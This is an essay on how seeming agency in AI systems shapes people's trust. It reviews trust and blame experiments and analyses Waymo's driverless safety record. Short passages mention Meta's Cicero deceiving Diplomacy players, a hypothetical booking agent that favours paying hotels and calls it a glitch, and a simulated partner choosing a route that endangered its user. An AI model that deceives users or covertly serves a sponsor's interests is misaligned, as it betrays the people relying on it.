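On the aims view, when a machine seems to be making choices, people have good reason to ask whose interests those choices serve. They cannot learn the answer from that impression, because a company can give a warm voice to an assistant that works for its sponsors.

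Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found evidence that people may think a system has better aims when it seems more like a person. They showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant that summarized a post about COVID-19 vaccines, and some participants saw a version with extra functions or explanations. After the researchers controlled for how intelligent participants thought the assistant was, those who saw it as more like a person also tended to rate it as more benevolent (a standardized coefficient of 0.34), but they did not rate its integrity (0.07) or ability (0.02) reliably higher.

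Mao and colleagues had prepared all the assistant's text in advance, and everyone in the same experimental group saw the same text, so the assistant did nothing more for the people who thought it cared about them. The result does not prove that seeing the assistant as a person caused the higher ratings. Participants answered all the questions in one survey, and believing that the assistant meant well may have made it seem more like a person.

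People can also make the opposite mistake of overlooking a system's aims when it seems to have no agency. A booking site with no name, voice or personality can still favour hotels that pay it, and its users may never consider whether it does.

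## Whether seeming more like an agent wins a machine more trust

People may be impressed by a machine that seems like an agent, but they may also be wary of it. A traveller who never thinks about the aims of a plain booking site, for example, may wonder about the aims of an assistant that talks and makes plans. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, Vanneste and Puranam (2024) set out a theory of how these reactions combine and conclude that making an AI system seem more like an agent may increase or decrease people's trust in it.

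### Three pathways

Vanneste and Puranam say that people usually see modern AI as having more agency than other technologies but less than humans. INSEAD Knowledge's account of the theory for general readers, *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, attributes this impression to how the systems work. Modern neural networks learn from data rather than following rules written by their designers, as older AI did, so their behaviour is harder to predict. Users who don't understand how a system reached a conclusion are also more likely to assume that it has agency.

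In an earlier version of the paper, the two researchers noted that scholars who study trust between people assume that the trusted party has agency, while those who study technology don't, and write of "confidence" instead. Mayer and colleagues relied on the same distinction when they denied that a farmer trusts the weather. If perceived agency comes in degrees, users can see a machine as having more agency than the weather but less than a colleague, and that perception can change.

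The theory contains three pathways from perceived agency to trust. In the simplest, the capability pathway, a machine that seems able to think and plan also seems better at its job, and so does the company that built it. The second pathway shifts people's attention from the designer to the machine. INSEAD Knowledge compares this to a puppet show: "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." Because people see the machine as more responsible for its actions, they care more about whether it is trustworthy and less about whether its designer is.

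The third pathway is betrayal aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more when it comes from a trusted agent's choice than when it comes from chance. The more a machine seems to make its own choices, the worse its users expect to feel if it lets them down.

This example uses invented numbers to show how trust could rise and then fall. Suppose that letting a program book a trip saves a traveller $20 worth of time, and that a wrong booking costs $100. The program works equally well however it looks, but its appearance changes how often the traveller expects it to fail and how much extra pain, measured in dollars, a failure would cause.

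| How the program seems | Expected error rate | Extra pain of a failure | Expected benefit per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a web form | 10% | $0 | $10.00 |
| Like an assistant that plans | 5% | $50 | $12.50 |
| Almost like a person | 4% | $300 | $4.00 |

The traveller expects to benefit more from the assistant than from the web form because they expect half as many mistakes. Making the assistant seem almost human lowers the expected error rate only slightly but makes a failure six times as painful. Had the pain stayed at $50, the expected benefit would have risen again, to $14. With different numbers, trust could rise throughout or fall throughout.

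A theory that permits all of these patterns is hard to refute by measuring trust alone. In several of the later studies of talking cars, human-like features made no significant difference to trust. The effects of capability and betrayal may have cancelled each other out, or the features may have had no effect. Researchers need to test each pathway separately to find out which explanation is right.

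The pathways also affect different terms in the earlier rule for checking a machine's work. Perceived capability changes q, the expected chance of an error, while fear of betrayal adds to L, the loss if an error happens. Someone could therefore know a machine's error rate exactly and still refuse to use it because they fear betrayal.

### Opacity, deception and harm

In September 2024, the same journal published *Delineation of Reasoning, Intentional Disclosure, and the Potential for Harm*, a critique by Killoran, Park and Kietzmann, who described it as an extension of the theory. They raised concerns about AI systems' opacity, capacity for betrayal and potential to do harm. Vanneste and Puranam responded in *Trust and Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

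The reply separates opacity from explainability when it discusses why people see agency in AI. A neural network can be opaque, in that nobody can follow its inner workings, and still come with a clear explanation of a given decision. If opacity makes a machine seem like an agent, an explanation need not remove that impression. It could even strengthen it, since agents give reasons.

A passenger whose taxi keeps doing surprising things has good reason to think it a worse driver. Yet if unpredictable behaviour makes a machine seem more like an agent, and seeming like an agent makes it look more capable, those surprises should make the taxi look more capable. The puppet comparison hides this conflict. The effect probably depends on what makes the machine seem like an agent, since a clever detour and an unexplained swerve may both suggest a mind, but only the detour suggests skill.

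The reply's evidence on betrayal is Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy player, which has proved capable of deception. A player who moves an army because of a false promise has been harmed by something other than poor performance. Supporters of the reliance-only view would say that a program cannot betray anyone because it cannot make a commitment. This is compatible with the theory, which only requires people to expect that the experience will feel like betrayal.

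How much a sense of betrayal matters depends on the harm at stake. In the table, the pain of a failure by the almost human program is three times the price of the wrong booking. A passenger in a driverless taxi risks injury or death, and it is less clear that feeling betrayed would make either much worse.

### Whether a mind suggests ability

The best test of who follows a machine's advice comes from *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025). The analysis covered 410 American adults, who answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

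Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and 20 other mental capacities. The researchers grouped ten of these under intelligence, including planning, choosing, deciding and reasoning, so this scale covers most of what other psychologists call agency. The other ten, such as fear, hope and pleasure, measured experience. ChatGPT averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

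When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. For someone who thought ChatGPT had almost no feelings, the researchers' statistical model associated a 10-point higher intelligence rating with about 3 percentage points more switching. Participants who rated its capacity for experience higher switched slightly less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, at least when they want facts. They add that the capacity for emotion could matter more for advice about relationships or mental health.

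Consciousness is the quality that worries many commentators most, but the evidence was fairly clear that people who saw ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to take its advice. The data were about 50 times more likely if the two had no correlation than if they had a positive one. These people did report trusting ChatGPT more in general (r = 0.25), so a researcher who had used only a questionnaire would have concluded that seeing consciousness in a machine makes people more trusting.

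People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT relied more on its advice, but the advice was no better than their own judgment. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers, so following it left their accuracy almost unchanged. Participants who happened to receive better advice didn't follow it more. The link between perceived intelligence and reliance is also a correlation, so it does not show that one caused the other. Someone who already finds ChatGPT useful at work might, for that reason, both rate its intelligence highly and follow its advice.

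In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people perceive language models. They randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos drew on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. People who watched the companion video rated language models higher on cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 on a seven-point scale, against 4.47 in the other groups) and on emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62).

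Viewers of the tool video, however, reported more trust in the models' outputs than viewers of the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). The tool video focused on tasks that suit language models, so it may have given people better grounds for confidence.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's prepared answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving in the area.

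The companion video again led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, but its viewers relied on Theta about as much as everyone else did, giving the same answer 77% of the time, compared with 74% to 76% in the other groups. Only the machine video had a clear effect on reliance. Its viewers agreed with the self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole.

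Chen and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect an effect of the size that Colombatto and colleagues' results imply, so it is only weak evidence against the capability pathway. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100. If a 10-point rise increases reliance by 3 percentage points, the video should have increased it by less than 3, but Chen and colleagues' estimate for each group was uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction. The two studies measured reliance differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that both could be right.

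So far, the evidence for the capability pathway is mainly correlational. The meta-analyses of human-like design and the experiment with Iris do not confirm it, because a name and a voice can also make a machine seem friendlier, which might be enough to explain the extra trust.

### From the designer to the machine

Experiments more directly support the shift of attention from the designer to the machine. *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) reports four randomized experiments on how far people's trust in an AI system's creator carries over to the system. Less trust carried over when the system was more autonomous. Giving users more power to steer the system also weakened the connection, while giving the creator more power to steer it strengthened the connection.

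These experiments concern how strongly one kind of trust depends on another, so they do not imply that autonomous systems win less trust overall. Whether they do depends on the company's reputation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a traveller rates a booking company 9 out of 10 for trustworthiness and its program 5. If the program seems like a web form and the company's score counts for 80%, the overall score is 8.2. If the program seems almost human and the company's score counts for only 20%, the overall score falls to 5.8. If the ratings were reversed, with 5 for the company and 9 for the program, the overall score would rise from 5.8 to 8.2 as the program came to seem more human.

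A company with a poor safety record therefore has a reason to make its machines seem independent, while a well-regarded company might do better to display its name on its cars and not give them personalities.

Saffarizadeh and colleagues provide causal evidence that autonomy weakens the link, but the result about users' steering suggests that perceived agency may not be the reason. People who can steer a system control more of what it does, so its creator's intentions matter less to them, even if they don't see the system as an agent. Autonomy could similarly make the creator's influence seem smaller, whether or not the system seems to have a mind.

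In the Ohio State survey, willingness to ride was related to ratings of the car's integrity but not the manufacturer's. This is also consistent with a shift of attention, but the same team's experiment did not show one. People still take some account of institutions, as Irlenbusch lists institutional distrust among the reasons people underuse AI that would benefit them.

When a machine seems more like an agent, people may pay more attention to the machine and less to the people behind it, which can be a mistake. A robotaxi's operator can change the software in every car in the fleet, so a passenger who judges only the car because it seems to make its own decisions overlooks the people who decide how it will drive next month. By contrast, someone who has given an AI agent detailed instructions has a better reason to worry less about its maker, unless the maker's instructions take priority.

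### The fear of betrayal

Economists detect betrayal aversion by comparing the risks people accept from chance with those they accept from other people. Suppose someone will bet $10 on a lottery that pays $20 or nothing if the chance of winning is at least 40%. They will hand $10 to a stranger, who can return $20 or keep everything, only if at least 55% of strangers return the $20. The possible gains and losses are identical, so the person probably requires the extra 15 points because they want to avoid being cheated as well as losing the money.

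A 2008 study by Bohnet and colleagues found evidence of betrayal aversion in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, a later paper in Management Science, examines the role of betrayal aversion in people's use of algorithms.

*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on a second player, who can share the proceeds or keep them. For some participants the second player was a human, and for others it was a machine programmed to share with the same probability as humans did. The risk of loss was therefore the same in both cases, but only a human could intend the loss.

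Participants trusted the humans less. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about how others would behave and their attitudes to ambiguity (risks with unknown odds). Software that reads emotions from faces also detected more anger towards the human players while participants were still deciding.

This experiment is good causal evidence that people are more reluctant to trust a person who can betray them than a machine that offers the same odds. But it supports only part of the betrayal pathway, because the machine in the game was little more than a lottery, with almost no apparent agency. Vanneste and Puranam's argument also depends on the fear of betrayal growing as a machine seems more like an agent. An experiment could test this by keeping the odds fixed and giving some of the machines a name, a voice and apparent plans.

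People do not always prefer to deal with machines, either. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports PNAS Nexus research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that AI was making decisions for the other person. They behaved normally when they were unsure whether AI was involved. The AI stood in for a partner who had chosen to hand over the decision, which some players may have found insulting. Players also had no assurance that the AI would behave as people usually do, whereas the machine in the trust game was designed to copy human behaviour.

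If the betrayal pathway does apply to machines, supporters of the performance view have to decide whether the extra pain should count. It harms the person who feels it, just as a fear of flying harms a nervous passenger. But a traveller who rejects a reliable booking agent because its failure would feel like treachery loses a useful service over an impression that its designers could remove with a plainer interface. INSEAD Knowledge similarly suggests that designers could reduce perceived agency where the fear of betrayal keeps people from useful AI, and could also adjust it to lower trust where people rely on AI too much.

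### Blame after a crash

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed driverless cars more than human drivers for the same crash. One might expect the opposite if the fear of betrayal correctly predicts that people react more strongly when an agent fails than when an object does.

In two studies, 198 and 317 participants read short stories about crashes and rated how much the driver was to blame. The stories were the same whether the driver was human or machine. Some mistakes happened in simple situations and others in complex ones that demanded more skill. The second study added novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

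Participants blamed machines more than humans for mistakes, whether the situation was new or required quick calculation. The researchers had thought people might excuse machines in the first case and blame them more in the second. Participants did assign less blame when the situation was harder. In the second study, blame for human and machine drivers averaged about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

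Participants thought mistakes were slightly more likely with a machine driving, so disappointed expectations do not explain the extra blame. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard even while doubting that machines will meet it. Some of the blame given to the machine may instead have been meant for the people who built it, because participants rated the driver and had no separate rating for the manufacturer.

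One finding does resemble betrayal, in that participants who judged machine drivers blamed them more if they had more trust in automated vehicles, while trust in other drivers did not predict blame for human drivers. But trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame, and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

Comparing people with cars changes many things besides perceived agency. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) instead compared AI systems that seemed to have more or less of a mind. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about moral violations inspired by real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer and 35% to the company. Each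 extra point of perceived mind, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company.

The other two studies were experiments. In one, some of the 163 participants read a profile of the AI responsible for an unfair decision, which described it as "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who had a dog and liked hiking and Star Wars. They saw more of a mind in the AI than participants who read no such profile, and they rated it more at fault (3.03 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale). But they didn't blame the company any less, and if anything rated it slightly more at fault. The profile made no difference to how much participants liked or trusted the AI.

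In the last study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player who could make intentional decisions, while others read about a nameless AI. Participants again divided responsibility into shares totaling 100%. They assigned 10% to Tony and 6% to the nameless AI. The company's share was 23% when the AI was Tony and 29% when it was nameless.

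These experiments give causal evidence that an AI with a more human profile attracts more blame, though the profiles made it seem better able both to feel and to plan. The evidence that companies are blamed less as a result is much weaker. That effect appeared only when the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so more blame for the AI necessarily meant less for someone else. In the experiment with Tony, Joo also used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would have doubled the p-values of 0.04 and 0.045, putting both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

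The AI's small share of the blame is at least as important. Even an AI with a name, a guitar and intentional decisions received a tenth of it, and participants assigned most of the rest to the people and organizations around the AI. They mostly avoided the outcome that supporters of the reliance-only view fear, in which talk of machine agency leaves nobody responsible. But they took part in early 2022, and people might now assign a larger share to AI agents, which act with much less supervision than the systems in Joo's stories.

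### Harm by mistake and harm by choice

After a machine fails, the user has to decide whether to trust it again, and that may depend on why it failed. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students carry out two simulated military missions on a computer. A partner with a sensor for explosives led the way. The partner was a virtual soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the others.

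Partway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. In one mission, the partner later said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, and that it knew this had exposed the student to danger. The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the partner's explanation.

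| Average rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When students heard that an error had caused the explosion, they thought almost as well of the partner's benevolence and integrity as they had at the start. When they heard that a choice had caused it, they thought even less of the partner's benevolence than they had immediately after the explosion. Yet the partner had put the mission ahead of the student's safety, as a commander might, rather than acting selfishly.

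Surprisingly, admitting to a weak sensor improved the partner's rating for ability. Some students treated the sensor as separate from the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of its body. One wrote, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect," as if the robot had a mind that received bad data from its equipment. The wording may also have helped, since "I failed to advise you correctly" sounds rather like an apology and the explanation of the choice contained nothing similar. The difference in results between error and choice may therefore partly reflect whether the partner admitted a fault or defended a decision.

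Kox and colleagues' students reacted to the robot and the soldier in the same way, though earlier research had suggested they would not. In one study of a runaway trolley, people blamed humans for diverting it so that it killed fewer people, and blamed robots for failing to do so. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from a series of experiments that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. Kox and colleagues' students seemed to judge both by their intentions. But each group had only 22 students, and they rated the soldier only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 2.2 for the robot, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between how people judge humans and machines.

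The comparison between error and choice is more secure because every student heard both explanations and the researchers varied the order. It comes closest here to causal evidence that people can lose trust in a machine as the betrayal pathway predicts. The loss depended on what the machine appeared to have chosen on that occasion, and a more human appearance made no detectable difference.

This may help explain another result that seems to contradict the theory. *Almost Human* (de Visser and colleagues, 2016), which Colombatto and colleagues cite, found that people were more reluctant to change their trust in human-like agents after seeing them make errors. If failure by an agent always felt like betrayal, trust in human-like agents should fall faster. But people may forgive errors more readily in something that resembles a person, because they expect people to make mistakes and machines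 to be perfect. The theory's prediction fits harmful choices better than it fits errors.

This kind of forgiveness can be expensive. Suppose an update causes a likeable booking agent to get one trip in 20 wrong instead of one in 1,000. If a wrong booking costs $1,000 and a check costs $5, as assumed earlier, a user who still trusts the agent too much to check it will lose an average of $50 a trip. Someone with a less likeable agent might start checking after the first mistake.

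Companies also benefit when people mistake their machines' choices for errors. If a booking agent sends a traveller to an overpriced hotel because the hotel paid for the recommendation, the company can call it a glitch and apologize. Judging by the students' reactions, the traveller may then think almost as well of the agent's intentions as before, and not realize that it is likely to do the same thing on the next trip.

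## What a driving record can prove, and whether the public follows it

On the performance view, a driverless taxi's record should largely settle how far to trust it, because crashes are fairly easy to count while a machine's intentions are hard to judge. But fatal crashes are rare, so a fleet can drive a very long way without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

### The rule of three

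Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of this record is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance is 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 million miles without a death, for example, the upper bound is about one death per 100 million miles.

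Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

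A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound on the death rate after one death in n miles is roughly 4.7/n. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers can take far longer. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the 100 cars about 500 years. The human rate may also change in the meantime. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

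Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended adding other methods, such as simulation, and writing regulations that change as evidence comes in.

The 95% figure means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. It does not mean that the fleet is 95% likely to be safer, because that also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a system safety mailing list, argues that developers always have some earlier evidence, so it is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to it.

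Suppose an engineer gives a fleet a 50% chance of being as deadly as human drivers and a 50% chance of being five times safer. After 275 million miles without a death, the engineer should be 92% confident that it is safer. A colleague who started at 10% should now be 55% confident.

### Why injuries settle the matter sooner

More common events require fewer miles. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a fleet needs 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its injury rate is no higher. Showing a 20% lower injury rate takes about 161 million miles, one-seventieth of the distance needed to show the same improvement in deaths.

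Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had no crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone in three of the five areas for which the company publishes results. For those areas, the table uses the rule of three to put an upper bound on the rate of such crashes and compares it with the estimated rate for human drivers on similar streets.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
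|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's clean record is convincing in Los Angeles and only just sufficient in Austin. In Atlanta it is weak evidence, because human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash. But when minor injuries are included, Waymo had about seven injury crashes in Atlanta against about 56 expected from human drivers, a difference far too large to be luck.

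However, injury crashes are only indirect evidence about deaths. A fleet that avoided most minor collisions could still kill more people than human drivers do if its few failures happened at high speed.

By the same rule, most people can learn little about an AI agent's reliability from their own use of it. With the costs assumed earlier, a traveller should stop checking a booking agent's work only if it gets fewer than one booking in 200 wrong. Establishing this from personal experience would take about 600 bookings in a row without a mistake, which is more than most people make.

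### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet would have taken about 12 years to drive that far. Waymo compares the number of crashes in those miles with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
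|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |

(The counts in the first three rows are approximate, worked out from Waymo's percentages and differences.)

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its advantage is greatest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The advantage is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, perhaps because a taxi can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

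The company does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, the company's 271 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

### How to build a human benchmark

The figures for Waymo's taxis are fairly simple counts, but those for human drivers are estimates. To make them, Waymo starts with police reports and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since crowded areas usually have more crashes.

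Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, whereas American regulators require companies to report even minor ones. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Even without this correction, its taxis have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 82% with it. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes that set off airbags, so those rates are probably too low and understate its taxis' advantage.

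The weighting by location matters most in San Francisco, where the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86, so most of its unusually large advantage in San Francisco comes from the high benchmark. Someone who distrusts that benchmark could use the Los Angeles one instead, and Waymo's San Francisco rate would still be 73% lower.

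Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which could reduce injuries even if they crashed as often as other cars. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off are down by the same 82%. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared the taxis' insurance claims with those for recent car models, which tend to have better safety features. Over 25 million miles, the taxis had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

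Waymo does not adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also cannot compare its taxis with professional drivers or with sober, attentive ones, because nobody publishes enough data on how far these groups drive. Its average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

### What independent researchers found

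Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization funded by insurers, provided one in July 2026. It reviewed crash reports that several companies had submitted to regulators from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, it judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

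IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's taxis had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. Counting all police-reportable crashes, the taxis had 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 4% more, though the sample was small.

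This is good support for Waymo's main conclusion, because the researchers used a different method and found a similar result for injuries. It is not fully independent, since they relied on the companies' crash reports and on the mileage that Waymo volunteers. Companies can file false reports, as Cruise did with regulators, although Waymo lets other researchers download the data behind its results.

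A report by Impact NYC found that Waymo's taxis have fewer injury crashes overall than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles, but a much higher rate of crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. Miller (2026) quotes this finding in the newsletter Changing Lanes and rejects it. Professional drivers are a sensible comparison for a taxi service, but by Waymo's count its taxis had only about three crashes that serious in 271 million miles. With so few, reclassifying one or two could change the rate a great deal.

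### Recalls and investigations

A taxi can do something dangerous without hitting anyone, and crash statistics won't include it. Regulators acted on several such cases in the autumn of 2026.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways over two incidents. Three Waymo taxis drove into an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its markets. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second halt to its California freeway rides that year.

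Days later, the company issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the remedy may be only a software update. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned taxis that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted 11 such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Its remedy for now is to keep the taxis off freeways.

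Another investigation concerns a repair that may not have worked. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its taxis were passing stopped school buses, and said it had already updated every affected car by mid-November. But most of the violations under federal review happened after November. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The agency had opened a separate investigation in January, after a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

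These cases can occur even with a low crash rate. A driver who is excellent almost everywhere but ignores school buses may go years without hurting anyone, because usually no child is in the way. Regulators do not have to wait for a child to be hit before they act. Passengers and parents also have good reason to trust the taxis less around school buses than in ordinary traffic, consistent with Lee and See's idea of specificity in trust.

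### Where the record stops

Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, which California's ban covered, because the company has driven too few miles on them for a meaningful comparison. The 82% reduction in injury crashes therefore applies only to ordinary streets.

The comparison also covers only five areas, while Waymo operates in 15 American cities. Waymo's injury-crash rate was fairly similar in all five, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, even though the human benchmarks varied more than threefold. This is reasonable evidence that the taxis would do well in another warm city with similar roads, but much weaker evidence that they would do well in Denver, because the five areas get hardly any snow.

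A less visible limit is that Waymo's record combines miles driven with many versions of its software, so a bad update would barely change the overall crash rate at first. Suppose the fleet drives 5 million miles a week and an update doubles its rate of injury crashes. After a week, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69 per million miles. An engineer looking at that week alone would see about seven injury crashes instead of three or four, and would need several more weeks of data to be confident that something was wrong. Serious crashes are so rare that a doubling might go unnoticed for a year or more.

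Waymo says it evaluates each software release separately before using it on the road. Passengers in newly updated taxis therefore rely partly on those tests, most of which they cannot inspect, and partly on the miles that earlier versions drove. Companies can also replace the model inside an AI agent overnight, so a user's long run of good results may have come from a model the agent no longer uses.

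Waymo's record also doesn't show how safe other companies' taxis are. In the IIHS data, Waymo had 89 police-reportable crashes and its competitor Zoox had 10, but Zoox had not published its mileage. If Zoox's cars drove a tenth as far as Waymo's, the two companies' crash rates would be about the same. If they drove a hundredth as far, Zoox's rate would be about 11 times Waymo's. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), inconsistent reporting leaves people without a common standard for judging companies' safety claims and adds to their distrust.

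The record applies even less to supervised cars, because their safety also depends on a human driver, who may trust the system so much that they stop paying attention.

### What the public thinks

Most people are much more wary of driverless cars than you would expect from Waymo's record on city streets. In a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. In May, 32% of respondents to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, while 61% were not.

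Wariness is also common outside the United States. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* compared attitudes in November 2026. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that British people were the most uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car. Most Londoners feel uncomfortable too, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, although they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as those with human drivers.

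General discomfort can have many causes, so questions about crashes are more informative. Between February and May 2026, University of Southern California researchers asked 1,280 Los Angeles County residents about several forms of transport. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% considered driverless taxis safe from crashes, the lowest figure of any form of transport in the survey. Yet Waymo's taxis had driven 67 million miles in the area by the end of June without killing or seriously injuring anyone.

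This looks like undertrust, and it may do harm if people turn to more dangerous ways of travelling. The researchers add that residents may distrust other drivers' reactions to the taxis more than the technology. That would be a reasonable concern, but Waymo's figures already include crashes that other drivers cause.

Some people seem to be becoming more willing to ride in robotaxis. In early October, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported on an American poll that found this. Later that month, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo had worsened during 2026 while their willingness to consider using it had grown.

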